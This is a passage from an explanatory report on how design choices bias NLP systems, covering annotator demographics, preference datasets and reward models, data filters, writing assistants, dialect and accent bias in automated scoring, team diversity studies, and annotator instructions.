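Pei and Jurgens fitted regressions for every task except rewriting. Each coefficient estimates how much a group differs from a reference group on the same items, with the other traits held equal. Offensiveness and politeness use five-point scales, and reading accuracy runs from 0 to 1. These are some of the coefficients, with "n.s." marking those that were not statistically significant:

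| Comparison | Reading accuracy | Politeness | Offensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, compared with Asian | −0.092 | 0.192 | 0.184 |
| Hispanic, compared with Asian | −0.149 | 0.057 (n.s.) | −0.405 |
| White, compared with Asian | −0.062 | 0.060 | −0.104 |
| Women, compared with men | −0.031 | −0.042 | −0.022 (n.s.) |
| Aged 50–54, compared with 18–25 | 0.116 | 0.305 | −0.141 |
| College degree, compared with high school | 0.027 (n.s.) | −0.145 | −0.015 (n.s.) |
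| Graduate degree, compared with high school | 0.060 | −0.135 | 0.052 (n.s.) |

The choice of reference group affects how large the gaps in the table look. In reading accuracy, Black annotators are 0.092 below Asian annotators but only 0.030 below White annotators.

The regressions also overstate statistical significance because they ignore each annotator's personal habits. If those habits account for 10% of the variance that remains after allowing for differences between items, the standard errors should be about 2.4 times as large for politeness, where each person rated 50 emails, and 1.4 times as large for reading, where each person answered ten questions. By this rough calculation, the differences between women and men and between White and Asian annotators would no longer be significant on either task. The politeness differences by education and the lower reading accuracy of Hispanic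 annotators would remain significant.

In the politeness results, people with degrees rated the same emails as less polite than people without degrees did. This is a difference of view, and there is no answer key to show which group is right. An email assistant trained only on graduates' ratings will fit graduates' sense of politeness. The remedy is to collect ratings from both groups and keep them separate.

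Reading accuracy is different, because the passage usually determines the answer. Pei and Jurgens point out that the gaps resemble known inequalities in American education, though they could not test the cause with their survey. Adding a group's misreadings to the key would make the key worse. But removing everyone who scores poorly would exclude Black and Hispanic annotators more often than others, and if the same people would have gone on to rate politeness, their views would be lost there too. It is better to collect several answers to each question and have someone check the disputed ones against the passage.

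Some of the apparent mistakes were correct answers. The questions came from SQuAD, a standard reading test, and the scoring measured how many words an annotator's answer shared with the official one. If the official answer is "Normandy" and someone highlights "Normandy in northern France", they have found all of the official answer, but only a quarter of their words match it. Their score, which combines the two proportions, is 0.4 out of 1. Pei and Jurgens found that annotators often highlighted too much. If some groups do this more than others, they will score lower even when they understand the passage equally well.

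The official answers also contained errors. Pei and Jurgens examined 50 questions on which the crowd's answer did not fully match SQuAD's. The paper's wording is ambiguous, but it appears that only the official answer was right in 12 cases, only the crowd's in 8, and neither in 2. Both were presumably acceptable in the other 28. By this count, the official answer was wrong in about a fifth of these disagreements. A team should correct the key and rescore the answers before concluding that a group reads less accurately.

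To tell a mistake from a difference of view, a team can show annotators the evidence for the official answer and ask whether they would change theirs. An annotator who misread a date will probably do so, but if an annotator keeps their answer and can explain why, the answer key may be too narrow.

Pei and Jurgens also compared the offensiveness ratings in their dataset, POPQUORN, with those in Ruddit, the dataset from which they took the comments. White annotators' average ratings correlated with Ruddit's scores at 0.66, while those of Black and Asian annotators correlated at only about 0.4. They inferred that White people had probably done most of the original labeling. But POPQUORN has about six White ratings and one Black rating per comment, so the White averages are less noisy. This difference in noise could produce correlations of 0.66 and roughly 0.45 even if both groups' views matched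 Ruddit equally well, so the correlations are weak evidence about who labeled Ruddit.

### When annotators' gender makes no clear difference

Not every task shows a difference between groups. In 2022 Biester, Sharma and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, compared men's and women's labels in four datasets:

| Task | Items | Men | Women | Ratings per item |
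|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the emotions in a headline | 1,000 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Rate how similar or related two words are | 498 | 196 | 157 | 39 |
| Rate how positive or negative a text is | 14,071 | 736 | 744 | 4 |
| Natural language inference (CommitmentBank) | 1,200 | 282 | 211 | 9 |

They first compared the overall spread of men's and women's ratings, testing each difference by shuffling the gender labels up to 10,000 times. The only significant difference was in how positive or negative people found a text. Men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often than women. For the inference task, the p-value was 0.76, so the small difference could easily be due to chance. They then tested whether annotators agreed more with their own gender's combined ratings than with the other gender's, and found no significant difference in any dataset.

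Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. The headline data could hardly have shown a difference even if one existed, because there are only ten ways to divide six people into two groups of three. The result for word similarity narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). The researchers also looked at charts of most of the ratings before deciding which difference to test, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are. This weakens the one positive finding and slightly strengthens the null result for inference. The study tested only gender, so it doesn't show whether race, age or nationality affects inference.

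Biester and colleagues suggest that gender may matter more when a task concerns identity, as hate speech detection does. The newer *P1SCO* (2026) found gender differences on a task less directly about identity, in which annotators labeled the social dimensions of posts on Reddit, YouTube and Instagram. Men applied more labels per post than women, and the two groups used particular labels at different rates. The difference in label choice was clear on Reddit and YouTube but weaker on Instagram (p = 0.033).

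The statistical test in *P1SCO* also doesn't account for annotators' personal habits, so the difference may look more certain than it is. Shuffling gender labels among annotators while keeping each person's annotations together, as Biester and colleagues did, would avoid this. A team can run that test on any dataset that records who made each annotation, and should choose which difference to test before looking at the results.

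## How to look for design bias in generated text, preference data and automated scoring

When a task has an answer key, a team can compare people's answers with the official ones. A request to a chatbot for a condolence letter has no such key, because many different letters would be acceptable, and another model would write a different one. Santy and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and doubted that their method would extend easily to systems that generate text.

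### Why free text is harder to rate

Comparing four long generated answers takes practice, whereas most people can decide in seconds whether a post is hateful. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) trained every annotator, tested their attention and had people check the reasons annotators gave for their choices. Training makes raters more consistent, but it can also teach them the developer's idea of a good answer, which would hide the bias a team is looking for. It is safer to teach raters the procedure, such as reading every answer to the end, and let them decide what makes an answer good.

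A single scale also mixes qualities that people agree about with qualities they don't. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people to rate the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged 86 to 89, and most people gave similar scores. Alignment with the person's values averaged 54, with answers spread over most of the scale. If two groups give a chatbot's answer the same overall rating, one may have liked its facts and the other its values. Separate scales help only if the groups understand them the same way, and the experts and crowdworkers in the SummEval panels apparently didn't.

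An evaluation can miss a gap between groups if it measures the wrong quality. The 2026 study *The Voice Behind the Words* compared the advice that speech models gave to people with six different English accents. Helpfulness varied with the speaker's accent, but 88% of the comparisons of respectfulness ended in ties, so a test of respectfulness alone would have found little difference.

### Comparing fixed outputs in pairs

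A team can keep the core of the 2023 method, in which different groups judge the same items, by asking people to choose between saved texts:

1. Write the prompts, generate the outputs once and save them, so that everyone judges the same texts.
2. Pair outputs that differ in one respect, for example a deferential and a direct version of an email to a manager, with similar content and length.
3. Recruit similar numbers of people from each group and show them all the same pairs in random order.
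4. Ask about one quality at a time, such as "Which would you rather send?", and allow ties.
5. Fit a statistical model that separates the effects of the pair, the group and the individual rater.
6. Check which version the product writes by default, and whose preference that matches.

Asking raters to choose between two texts removes one source of noise, because a generous rater and a strict one can make the same choice. But it doesn't record how strongly they feel, which is one reason Kirk and colleagues used a slider instead.

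For the emails, a simple version of the model in step 5 is:

log-odds of choosing the deferential email = pair effect + group effect + rater effect

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 0 means an even chance. The pair effect is how much people in general prefer the deferential version of this email. The group effect is how far a group's preference differs from that general preference, and the rater effect is how far one person's preference differs from their group's. Suppose the group effect is 0.5 for Indian raters and −0.5 for American raters. If people in general favor neither version, a typical Indian rater would choose the deferential email 62% of the time and a typical American rater 38%. If the deferential email is clumsily written and the pair effect is −1, those figures fall to 38% and 18%, but the model still estimates the same difference in preference between the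 groups.

The rater effect keeps the team from mistaking a few unusually formal raters for a difference between groups. This simple version leaves out ties, so the team should report how many there were.

*The Voice Behind the Words* used a related model, Plackett-Luce, which handles rankings of more than two options. The study's 18 human participants produced 420 partial rankings, each covering four of the six accents. Those rankings are enough for a rough check on the language model that did most of the judging, but 18 people are far too few to compare groups of raters.

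### Who supplied the choices in preference data

Developers already collect comparisons like these on a large scale. Preference data consists of people's choices between model outputs, which developers use to train models to give the kind of answer people prefer. Zhang and colleagues compared three open datasets: HH (which Anthropic released in 2022), PRISM, and their own Community Alignment dataset.

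| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Choices published per annotator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Balanced samples | None | US and UK (473 people) | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India (2,215 people) |
| People per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

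Nobody outside the company can check whose preferences a model learned from HH. PRISM, collected in late 2023, was a large improvement. Its participants were born in 75 countries, talked to 21 language models about topics of their choice and rated the answers. But they all spoke English and were still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

The ranking of the 21 models depended on who rated them. Mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa, and Llama-7b fell seven places in Asia. These shifts can't be traced to a single cause, because people in different regions asked about different things and even samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. But Kirk and colleagues found people who disagreed about answers to nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, so differences in topic can't explain all of the disagreement.

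Another of their experiments tested how the choice of raters affects the result. They repeatedly drew a small group of participants, let it pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. In the US sample, when 100 White people chose, the population as a whole did slightly better than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-White people did worse. The models and ratings stayed the same, so the loss came from the choice of raters, and it would have been hidden in an average over the whole population. No model could have satisfied everyone, since even the most popular one was people's favorite only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others.

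Recruiting more varied raters does not help if all the answers they see are alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all four candidate replies are secular, a religious annotator still has to choose one, and the dataset records that choice as a preference.

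To see how often this happens, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose among replies written to reflect different values along two dimensions, one from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned toward secular values and autonomy, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. The exact percentage is uncertain because each person's score on a dimension came from about seven choices at most.

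Only 15% of sets of four answers generated in the usual way included at least one that reflected traditional values. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", this share rose to 60%. The share of sets with at least one answer that emphasized security rose from 30% to 53%. The narrow range of answers offered to annotators is therefore largely a design choice, and it is easy to change. It is harder to establish why the models lean toward secular answers, because the lean could come from web text, earlier preference data or developers' instructions.

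Community Alignment uses these more varied answers. It has no annotators from Africa or East Asia, so it can't show what people there would choose.

### How reward models generalize their raters' preferences

Developers often use preference data to train a reward model, which gives each output a score. They then train the chatbot to write outputs that score highly. The usual method relies on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, in which the probability that people prefer output A to output B is:

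P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives to the two outputs. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities fit the raters' choices. The formula contains no term for the rater, so all the raters' choices contribute to a single score for each output.

Suppose 60% of group A and 20% of group B prefer a direct email to a deferential one. If group A supplies 90% of the raters, 56% of all choices favor the direct email, and it scores 0.24 higher than the deferential one. If the groups are equally large, only 40% favor the direct email, and it scores 0.41 lower. Each group's preferences are the same in both cases, so the change in who was recruited reversed the result. A chatbot trained on the first set of scores will tend to write direct emails for everyone, including group B, most of whom prefer deferential ones.

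*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into percentages and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models' answers were closest to those of Southerners and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with strong political ideologies ranked low. The ranking of income groups was much the same across models (a rank correlation of 0.91), but the ranking of ethnic groups varied much more (0.30). Naming a group in the prompt did not remove the bias.

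This order may reflect how divided each group is more than what its members think. If a reward model gives all the answers similar scores, its percentages will be nearly equal and will best match the group whose members disagree most. People with strong ideologies tend to answer alike, so they would rank low. A team repeating the audit should include an imaginary model that gives every answer the same score. If that model produces the same order, the audit has measured how divided the groups are. All seven reward models also date from about 2023, so the results don't describe current commercial products.

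The audit can't separate design bias from social bias in the training text, because it did not vary the raters, the preference data or the underlying language models. Elle also found stereotypes, a form of social bias, in the reward models. These stereotypes differed between models, so developers' choices probably affect which ones remain after training.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026), a newer audit that looked at dialect instead of opinions, found that reward models gave higher scores to words used only in African American English than to words used only in standard American English. But in complete pieces of reasoning, they often penalized the dialect, depending on the model and the task. A developer who tested a reward model with only a list of words could therefore conclude that it favored the dialect and miss the penalty in full answers.

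Elle also tried to find where in development such gaps arise. One possible source was the tokenizer, the software that splits text into pieces before a model reads it. A tokenizer may store "building" as one piece but split "buildin'" into three. Elle bypassed this splitting by making nine models read text one character at a time. If the tokenizer had caused the dialect gap in accuracy on reasoning problems, the gap should have shrunk, but it widened in five models and narrowed in four. This largely rules out the tokenizer's effect at the time of use, but not its effect during training, when the models learned from text split in the usual way.

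During training, each text shifts a model's internal settings in some direction. These directions differed more between standard and African American English versions of the same problem than between two unrelated texts in standard English. Training on more standard English is therefore unlikely to fully make up for missing African American English text, so it is important to know what developers discard.

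### What text filters remove

Developers collect far more web text than they use and cut it down with automatic filters. Quality filters may keep pages that resemble a reference collection, such as an encyclopedia, or that a language model predicts well. Toxicity filters discard pages that contain listed words or that a classifier scores as abusive.

Quality filters can remove text by minority writers because of how it is written. Mojarad and Tang cite a finding that this happens with African American English. Elle's experiments suggest one reason. In 93% of paired texts, language models predicted what came next with less certainty in the African American English version, so a filter based on predictability would probably remove more of it.

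Toxicity filters can also remove text about minorities, whoever wrote it. Perspective API scored "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74, so a filter with a cutoff of 0.5 would remove this harmless sentence. Word lists can similarly remove text that uses insults a group has reclaimed, and pages that quote abuse to report it.

Moderate differences in removal rates can have large effects. Suppose 1% of a collection of a million pages is in a minority dialect. A filter that removes 80% of the dialect pages and 60% of the others leaves 2,000 dialect pages and 396,000 others, which halves the dialect's share to about 0.5%. A second filter with the same removal rates would halve it again.

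To calculate removal rates for its own filters, a team needs an unfiltered sample of pages labeled by dialect and by the groups they discuss. It should also ask members of those groups to read some of the discarded pages, since a high removal rate could partly reflect spam or real abuse. Paired texts give a cleaner test. One collection Elle used pairs tweets in African American English with human rewrites in standard English. If a filter keeps the rewrite and discards the original, the wording caused the removal, not the subject.

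The cutoff, the word list and the reference collection are design choices, and a team can change each one and recalculate the rates. A classifier that associates a group's name with abuse has a social bias, but that bias removes pages only when someone chooses to filter with the classifier and sets a cutoff.

### Whose style writing assistants promote

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested whether writing suggestions pull people toward a Western style. They randomly assigned 60 people from India and 58 from the United States to write with or without autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote in English about a favorite food, a celebrity and a festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Suggestions appeared in grey when a writer paused, and the writer could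 accept them with one key or keep typing.

The suggestions sped up Americans' writing more than Indians'. They also made the Indian participants write more like Americans, in both what they mentioned and how they described it. Some described Indian food and festivals as an outsider might. In the paper's example, a writer thinking of Shah Rukh Khan sees "Sylvester Stallone" suggested and accepts it.

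Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a correlation, because the groups with and without suggestions should otherwise have been similar. But the groups were small, and only 24 Indians wrote unaided. The Indian participants also came from an English-language platform for paid research, so they don't represent Indian writers in general.

The study shows that the suggestions changed people's writing, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o's suggestions were Western. Its training text probably contains more about American life, and its developers' choices may also have contributed. The researchers point out that products with built-in suggestions usually give users no way to tell the model about their culture, which is a clear design choice. A further experiment could give some Indian participants suggestions from a model adapted to Indian writing. If their style stayed Indian, the problem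 would lie in the model's defaults rather than in autocomplete itself.

Rewriting tools can have a similar effect. SmarterArticles' *Kindly Do the Needful* (2026) describes a study by Satyam Kumar Navneet, Joydeep Chandra and Yong Zhang of how language models rewrite Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. Across 22,350 outputs, the models removed an average of 10.26% of the idioms, politeness conventions and other markers of these varieties. Mistral-7B removed 20.5% and Qwen3-8B removed 3.5%. Because these two models are similar in size, the gap suggests that developers have considerable control over the problem, though it doesn't show which of their choices matter.

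According to SmarterArticles, the rewrites kept the original meaning, with an average similarity of 0.748 (1 means identical). That is not obviously high, given that Elle measured 0.92 between tweets in African American English and their human rewrites. Scores from different similarity models aren't strictly comparable, but a team should ask speakers of the variety whether a rewrite still means the same thing.

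A user who asks for a "more professional" email wants its style changed, so they may welcome losing some local phrasing. The bias is in treating American or British phrasing as the professional kind. Researchers could test for this by asking Nigerian office workers which of two versions they would send to a Nigerian colleague.

Asking models to imitate a group's style does not reliably solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) had four language models continue texts from Reddit and YouTube by people of different social classes. On 94 measures of style, the models adapted only slightly to the writer's class, sometimes produced a caricature, and imitated upper-class writers better. Gaps in the training text or later training toward a polished style could explain these results, but the comparison can't separate the two causes.

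### Dialect and accent in automated scoring

Automated scoring systems rate people, such as job or rental applicants, on what they write or say, so a model's associations with a dialect can affect whether someone gets a home. In the 1960s, linguists developed the matched guise technique, in which listeners hear the same message in different languages or dialects and rate the speaker's character. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) adapted this technique to language models. Researchers give the model a text in one dialect and measure the probability it assigns to various adjectives as descriptions of the writer. They then repeat the test in another dialect and compare the probabilities.

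Chowdhury Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University applied the method to housing. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 sets of sentences, each set expressing one meaning in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They asked ten open-weight models to judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbor and roommate, which produced over half a million scores. The judgments used positive adjectives such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" and negative ones such as "shady" and "corrupt". The models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

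The Nigerian varieties help separate the effects of race and prestige, which earlier work on African American English confounded. African American English differs from standard English in both its prestige and the race of its typical speakers, so a penalty could reflect either. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin are both spoken mainly by Black Nigerians, but Nigerian Standard English has more prestige. If a model penalizes only Pidgin, it is probably responding to prestige or unfamiliar wording. If it penalizes both, it may be responding to nationality or race.

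Orji rightly argues that any difference in the scores must come from the dialect, because the sentences mean the same thing. The dialect could have this effect because the model has learned a prejudice against its speakers, or because the model responds badly to any text with unusual spelling. Adding misspelled standard English as a control would help separate these explanations. Both would harm an applicant, but the first is a social bias, while the second could come from a developer's failure to include enough text in the dialect.

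*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that every model tested linked dialect speakers with negative adjectives and showed the same bias when making decisions. Telling the models that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing them text written in that dialect. Unfamiliar spelling can't explain bias triggered by the label alone, so at least part of it is social prejudice.

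In *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models* (Smith, 2026), Abdullah calls the bias in the Dalhousie study covert because nobody tells the models or asks them anything about race. The bias appears in the probabilities of words, so ordinary tests of a model's answers would miss it. But a small difference in the probability of "reliable" may never change a decision. A company that screens tenants should therefore also submit matched applications to the complete system and count how many outcomes change.

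Style can affect automated scores even within standard English. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta et al., 2025) had language models score simulated job interviews using 100 pairs of questions and answers. The models gave lower scores to answers with hedges, such as "I think", even when the content was equivalent. If some groups hedge more, they will score lower. The cause could be a learned preference for confident speech or a scoring guide that rewards it. An employer can test whether the guide is responsible by rewriting it to cover only content and rescoring the same answers.

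A system judging spoken answers may respond to accent even when the words are identical, though the effect seems to depend heavily on the task. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) tested the speech model Voxtral on multiple-choice questions read in American, British and Indian accents. Accuracy ranged only from 78.75% to 80.5% across accents, while reversing the order of the options lowered it by 1 to 5.25 points, so accent mattered less than option order.

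Open-ended tasks leave more room for assumptions about the speaker. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' answers changed with accent, using recordings of 24 speakers. The average bias score was 8.25 for giving advice but only 1.97 for reviewing candidates. The lower score is somewhat reassuring for hiring, although a small average shift could still decide between similar candidates. The models ranked similarly on a second set of recordings with different accents (a rank correlation of 0.76), so an employer could reduce the problem by choosing a less biased model.

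Evidence that the quality of the advice varies with accent is less consistent. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, the model LFM2-Audio gave its most helpful answers to Southern British speakers and its least helpful to Eastern Europeans, a difference of 0.59 points. For Qwen3-Omni, the largest difference between accents was 0.14 points. But when a language model picked the best and worst answers from small sets, the results for other accents did not differ significantly from those for mainstream American English.

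None of these accent results shows whether the cause is too few accented recordings in training or a stereotype about the speakers. To investigate, a team can give the model a correct written transcript of the same speech. If the gap between accents disappears, the model was responding to the voice. The team can then check how accurately the model transcribes each accent. Many errors would suggest that the choice of training recordings is the cause, while a gap that remains among perfectly transcribed answers would suggest that the model learned an association with the accent.

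## Whether a different development team or different instructions reduce bias

A team that has found a gap between groups can diversify its members, or keep the same members and write different instructions for the annotators. Santy and colleagues recommended more diverse development teams but did not test whether they help. Researchers have tested parts of both ideas.

### Why the designers might matter

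People tend to notice problems they have faced themselves. A designer who has never read "presstitute" won't search for posts that contain it, write a definition of abuse that covers it, or realize that annotators have mislabeled it. An Indian journalist on the team might catch the problem at any of these points. Because the same few people often choose the texts, write the definitions and check the results, one gap in their knowledge can affect every step.

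A development team can learn which words insult a group without changing its members, for example by paying Indian journalists to review its word list. Adding one member from a group also doesn't give the team everything the group knows, since an English-speaking journalist in Delhi may not know the insults that people use in Tamil Nadu.

A convincing test would randomly assign teams of different composition to build a dataset for the same task on the same budget. Researchers would then train the same model on each dataset and measure how well it works for each group. Each team produces only one dataset, so the test would need about 63 teams of each kind to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the two kinds. None of the following studies comes close to such a test.

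*How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) examined models trained on existing Bengali datasets labeled for positive or negative sentiment, and found no significant evidence that the models' biases were related to the demographic backgrounds of the datasets' developers. However, most of the developers had similar identities, and the researchers had to leave out models whose developers' backgrounds were unknown. With so little variation, they could easily have missed a real effect.

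### An experiment with 400 engineers

The best experimental evidence comes from a task that doesn't involve language. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write software that predicts people's math scores from biographical details on a job application. About 80% of the engineers were university bootcamp students, and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer's software made predictions for 20,000 people. The data came from an international survey of adult skills that includes a math test, so the researchers knew the correct scores.

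They randomly assigned each engineer to one of four conditions:

| Condition | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrepresentative | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Unrepresentative | A reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Guidance | Unrepresentative | The reminder and a short paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples |

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call the unrepresentative data a "dataset of convenience" in their registered plan for the experiment, *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Training Data?*. It contained people who fit stereotypes about who is good at math, which biased it against women. All the engineers knew that their grade or bonus depended on accuracy, which the researchers measured on a representative population. The engineers therefore had an incentive to correct the bias. Many developers lack this incentive because they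 often test a model on data from the same source as its training data.

Better training data reduced bias most. About a third of its benefit came from the engineers' effort, since engineers with representative data worked longer and responded more to incentives. An extra hour of work probably helps more when the data is good.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by making the errors less erratic, but it did little about errors that consistently favored one gender. Engineers who understood the technical guidance reduced bias, although they may also have been more skilled. Most of those who received the guidance didn't follow it, and their software was worse than that of engineers who got only the reminder.

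The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. This result is more reliable for women, who made up 29% of the engineers, than for Black and Latino engineers, who made up about 5%. There were only roughly 20 Black and Latino engineers across four conditions, so the experiment could have missed a sizable difference for this group.

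The engineers' gender did matter when their predictions were averaged. Two men's software tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging their predictions removed few errors, whereas averaging a man's and a woman's predictions removed more. If two sets of predictions have errors with equal variance and correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the error variance by (1 + ρ)/2. With invented correlations of 0.6 for two men and 0.2 for a man and a woman, averaging would leave 80% and 60% of the variance, respectively.

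Averaging cannot remove a bias that both engineers share. If both underestimate women's scores by ten points, their average will too. The researchers also did the averaging themselves, using software that engineers had written for an individual assignment. The experiment therefore supports combining different people's work to improve accuracy, but it doesn't show what happens when a mixed team discusses a design.

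The study by Cowgill and colleagues also leaves out the decisions that designers' backgrounds seem most likely to affect. The researchers supplied the data and the question, so no engineer could choose texts, define "offensive" or recruit annotators. Unlike the answers on a math test, a label such as "offensive" depends on who judges. The study showed that the data mattered more than who wrote the code, but in an ordinary project somebody on the team also chooses the data.

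### What diverse teams notice

Two newer studies cover earlier decisions, though neither measured bias in a finished system. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) gave 27 pairs of software engineering students a list of possible features for a bank's AI system for loan decisions. Eight features promoted fair treatment, eight risked unfair treatment and eight were neutral. One risky feature would flag applicants from low-income neighborhoods for extra scrutiny. Each pair agreed on a rating for every feature, from 1 (do not build) to 4 (high priority).

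The researchers paired the students at random and asked about demographics only afterwards. They then compared 13 pairs in which at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+ with the 14 other pairs:

| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Risky features rejected (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given high priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Total decisions favoring fairness (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
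| Fair features rejected or risky ones given high priority (of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The LGBTQ-diverse pairs rejected about one more risky feature than the other pairs did, but gave high priority to fewer of the fair ones. Overall, they made 43% of the possible decisions in favor of fairness, compared with 41% for the other pairs. The small difference in errors may not exist. Every feature had a rating from 1 to 4, so subtracting the paper's other counts from the total should give the number of errors, which comes to 2.23 per LGBTQ-diverse pair and 2.21 per other pair.

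The researchers ran no significance tests because they considered the sample too small. They had recorded gender, race, disability and other traits, and after the sessions they chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation because it divided them into groups of similar size. That choice was reasonable, but the two groups may also have differed in the other traits. A pair of two LGBTQIA+ students would also have counted as diverse, so the comparison can't separate the effect of mixing people from the effect of the individuals' own views. The title's claim that diversity "promotes" fairness is much stronger than this evidence supports.

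The students' written reasons fit the idea that people notice different things. The LGBTQ-diverse pairs wrote more about inclusion and discrimination, while the other pairs put more weight on profit and technical needs.

In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) questioned 25 people on four AI projects, including sign language translation and facial recognition, at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. One participant said that a deaf colleague had made the team rethink how users would interact with the product. Another described expanding a dataset to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, because standard models had failed to represent them.

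These examples show how a colleague's experience can lead to a specific change in a design or dataset, but not how often this happens or whether a less diverse team would have made the same changes later. No participant reported conflict within a diverse team, although earlier research often reports it. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on reducing bias may have invited positive stories and that participants, who were not anonymous, may have given socially desirable answers. Two of the researchers also worked on the student experiment, so the studies are not fully independent.

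### Why noticing a problem doesn't fix it

Noticing a risk and coding a fix require different knowledge, so diverse teams might notice more risks even though women and minority engineers don't write less biased code. The students only had to recognize that a written description sounded unfair, while the engineers had to correct a skewed sample, which requires statistics that few people learn from personal experience.

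Suppose women make up half of a population but only 10% of the training data. A standard correction counts each woman nine times as heavily as each man. But if the women in the data are mainly those with low math scores, this correction gives those scores more influence. An engineer who knows from experience that the data misrepresents women may still choose a correction that makes the predictions worse.

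The reminder in the engineers' experiment was also very general. Telling someone that data may be biased doesn't tell them which people or words are missing. An Indian journalist could say that a dataset lacks "presstitute" and explain whom the word targets. The existing developers could then collect posts with the word and find annotators who know it.

A team therefore may not need to replace its developers, but someone who knows the affected group, such as a new colleague or a paid reviewer, should take part when it chooses texts and writes definitions. That person needs enough influence to change the plan, because a warning has no effect if the team has already spent its budget on the wrong texts. Communities can also lead the work, which raises further questions about recruitment and control.

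### How examples shape what annotators write

Dataset makers often ask annotators to write questions or sentences and show them a few examples first. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied the instructions for 14 English datasets, mostly question-answering datasets. They identified the most common wording pattern in each set of examples and searched for it in the finished dataset. On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of what the annotators wrote.

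Such a match could arise because the task calls for certain wording. To check, the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions with and without examples in the instructions. In a task about the duration of events, 68% of the questions used "how long" with examples and 38% without. In a task about working out whom a passage refers to, 32% of the questions asked for a name with examples and 8% without. The sample was small, but the differences are large.

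Examples in annotators' instructions can carry a viewpoint into a dataset. This may have happened with DROP, a test of numerical reasoning. In its instructions, 70% of the examples asked for a number of field goals, touchdowns, yards, points or years, and so did 62.5% of the questions in the finished dataset. Field goals and touchdowns come from American football, which is unfamiliar to many people outside the United States. The examples may not be the only cause, since annotators had to write questions about the passages they received, many of which described football games.

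A narrow set of examples can also make a model look better than it is. When Parmar and colleagues trained a small language model on seven of the datasets, it scored 7% lower on average on questions without the common pattern than on questions with it. The difference was about 3% for a larger model. Both models are old, and current ones may be less sensitive to wording.

Simply adding more examples may not help. In five datasets, the pattern was more common in the annotators' work than in the instructions, and these datasets had relatively many examples. The researchers recommend building a varied pool of examples and showing each annotator a different random selection. A team that wants to cover several countries could include examples from each. This is cheaper than hiring new developers, but people who know those countries still have to write or check the examples.

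### Asking for opinions or asking people to apply a rule

Instructions also determine whose opinion a label records. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, people give their own views, so the labels work like survey responses. In prescriptive annotation, everyone is told to apply the same rule, so the labels should reflect the view of whoever wrote the rule.

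To compare the approaches, the researchers randomly split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
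| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

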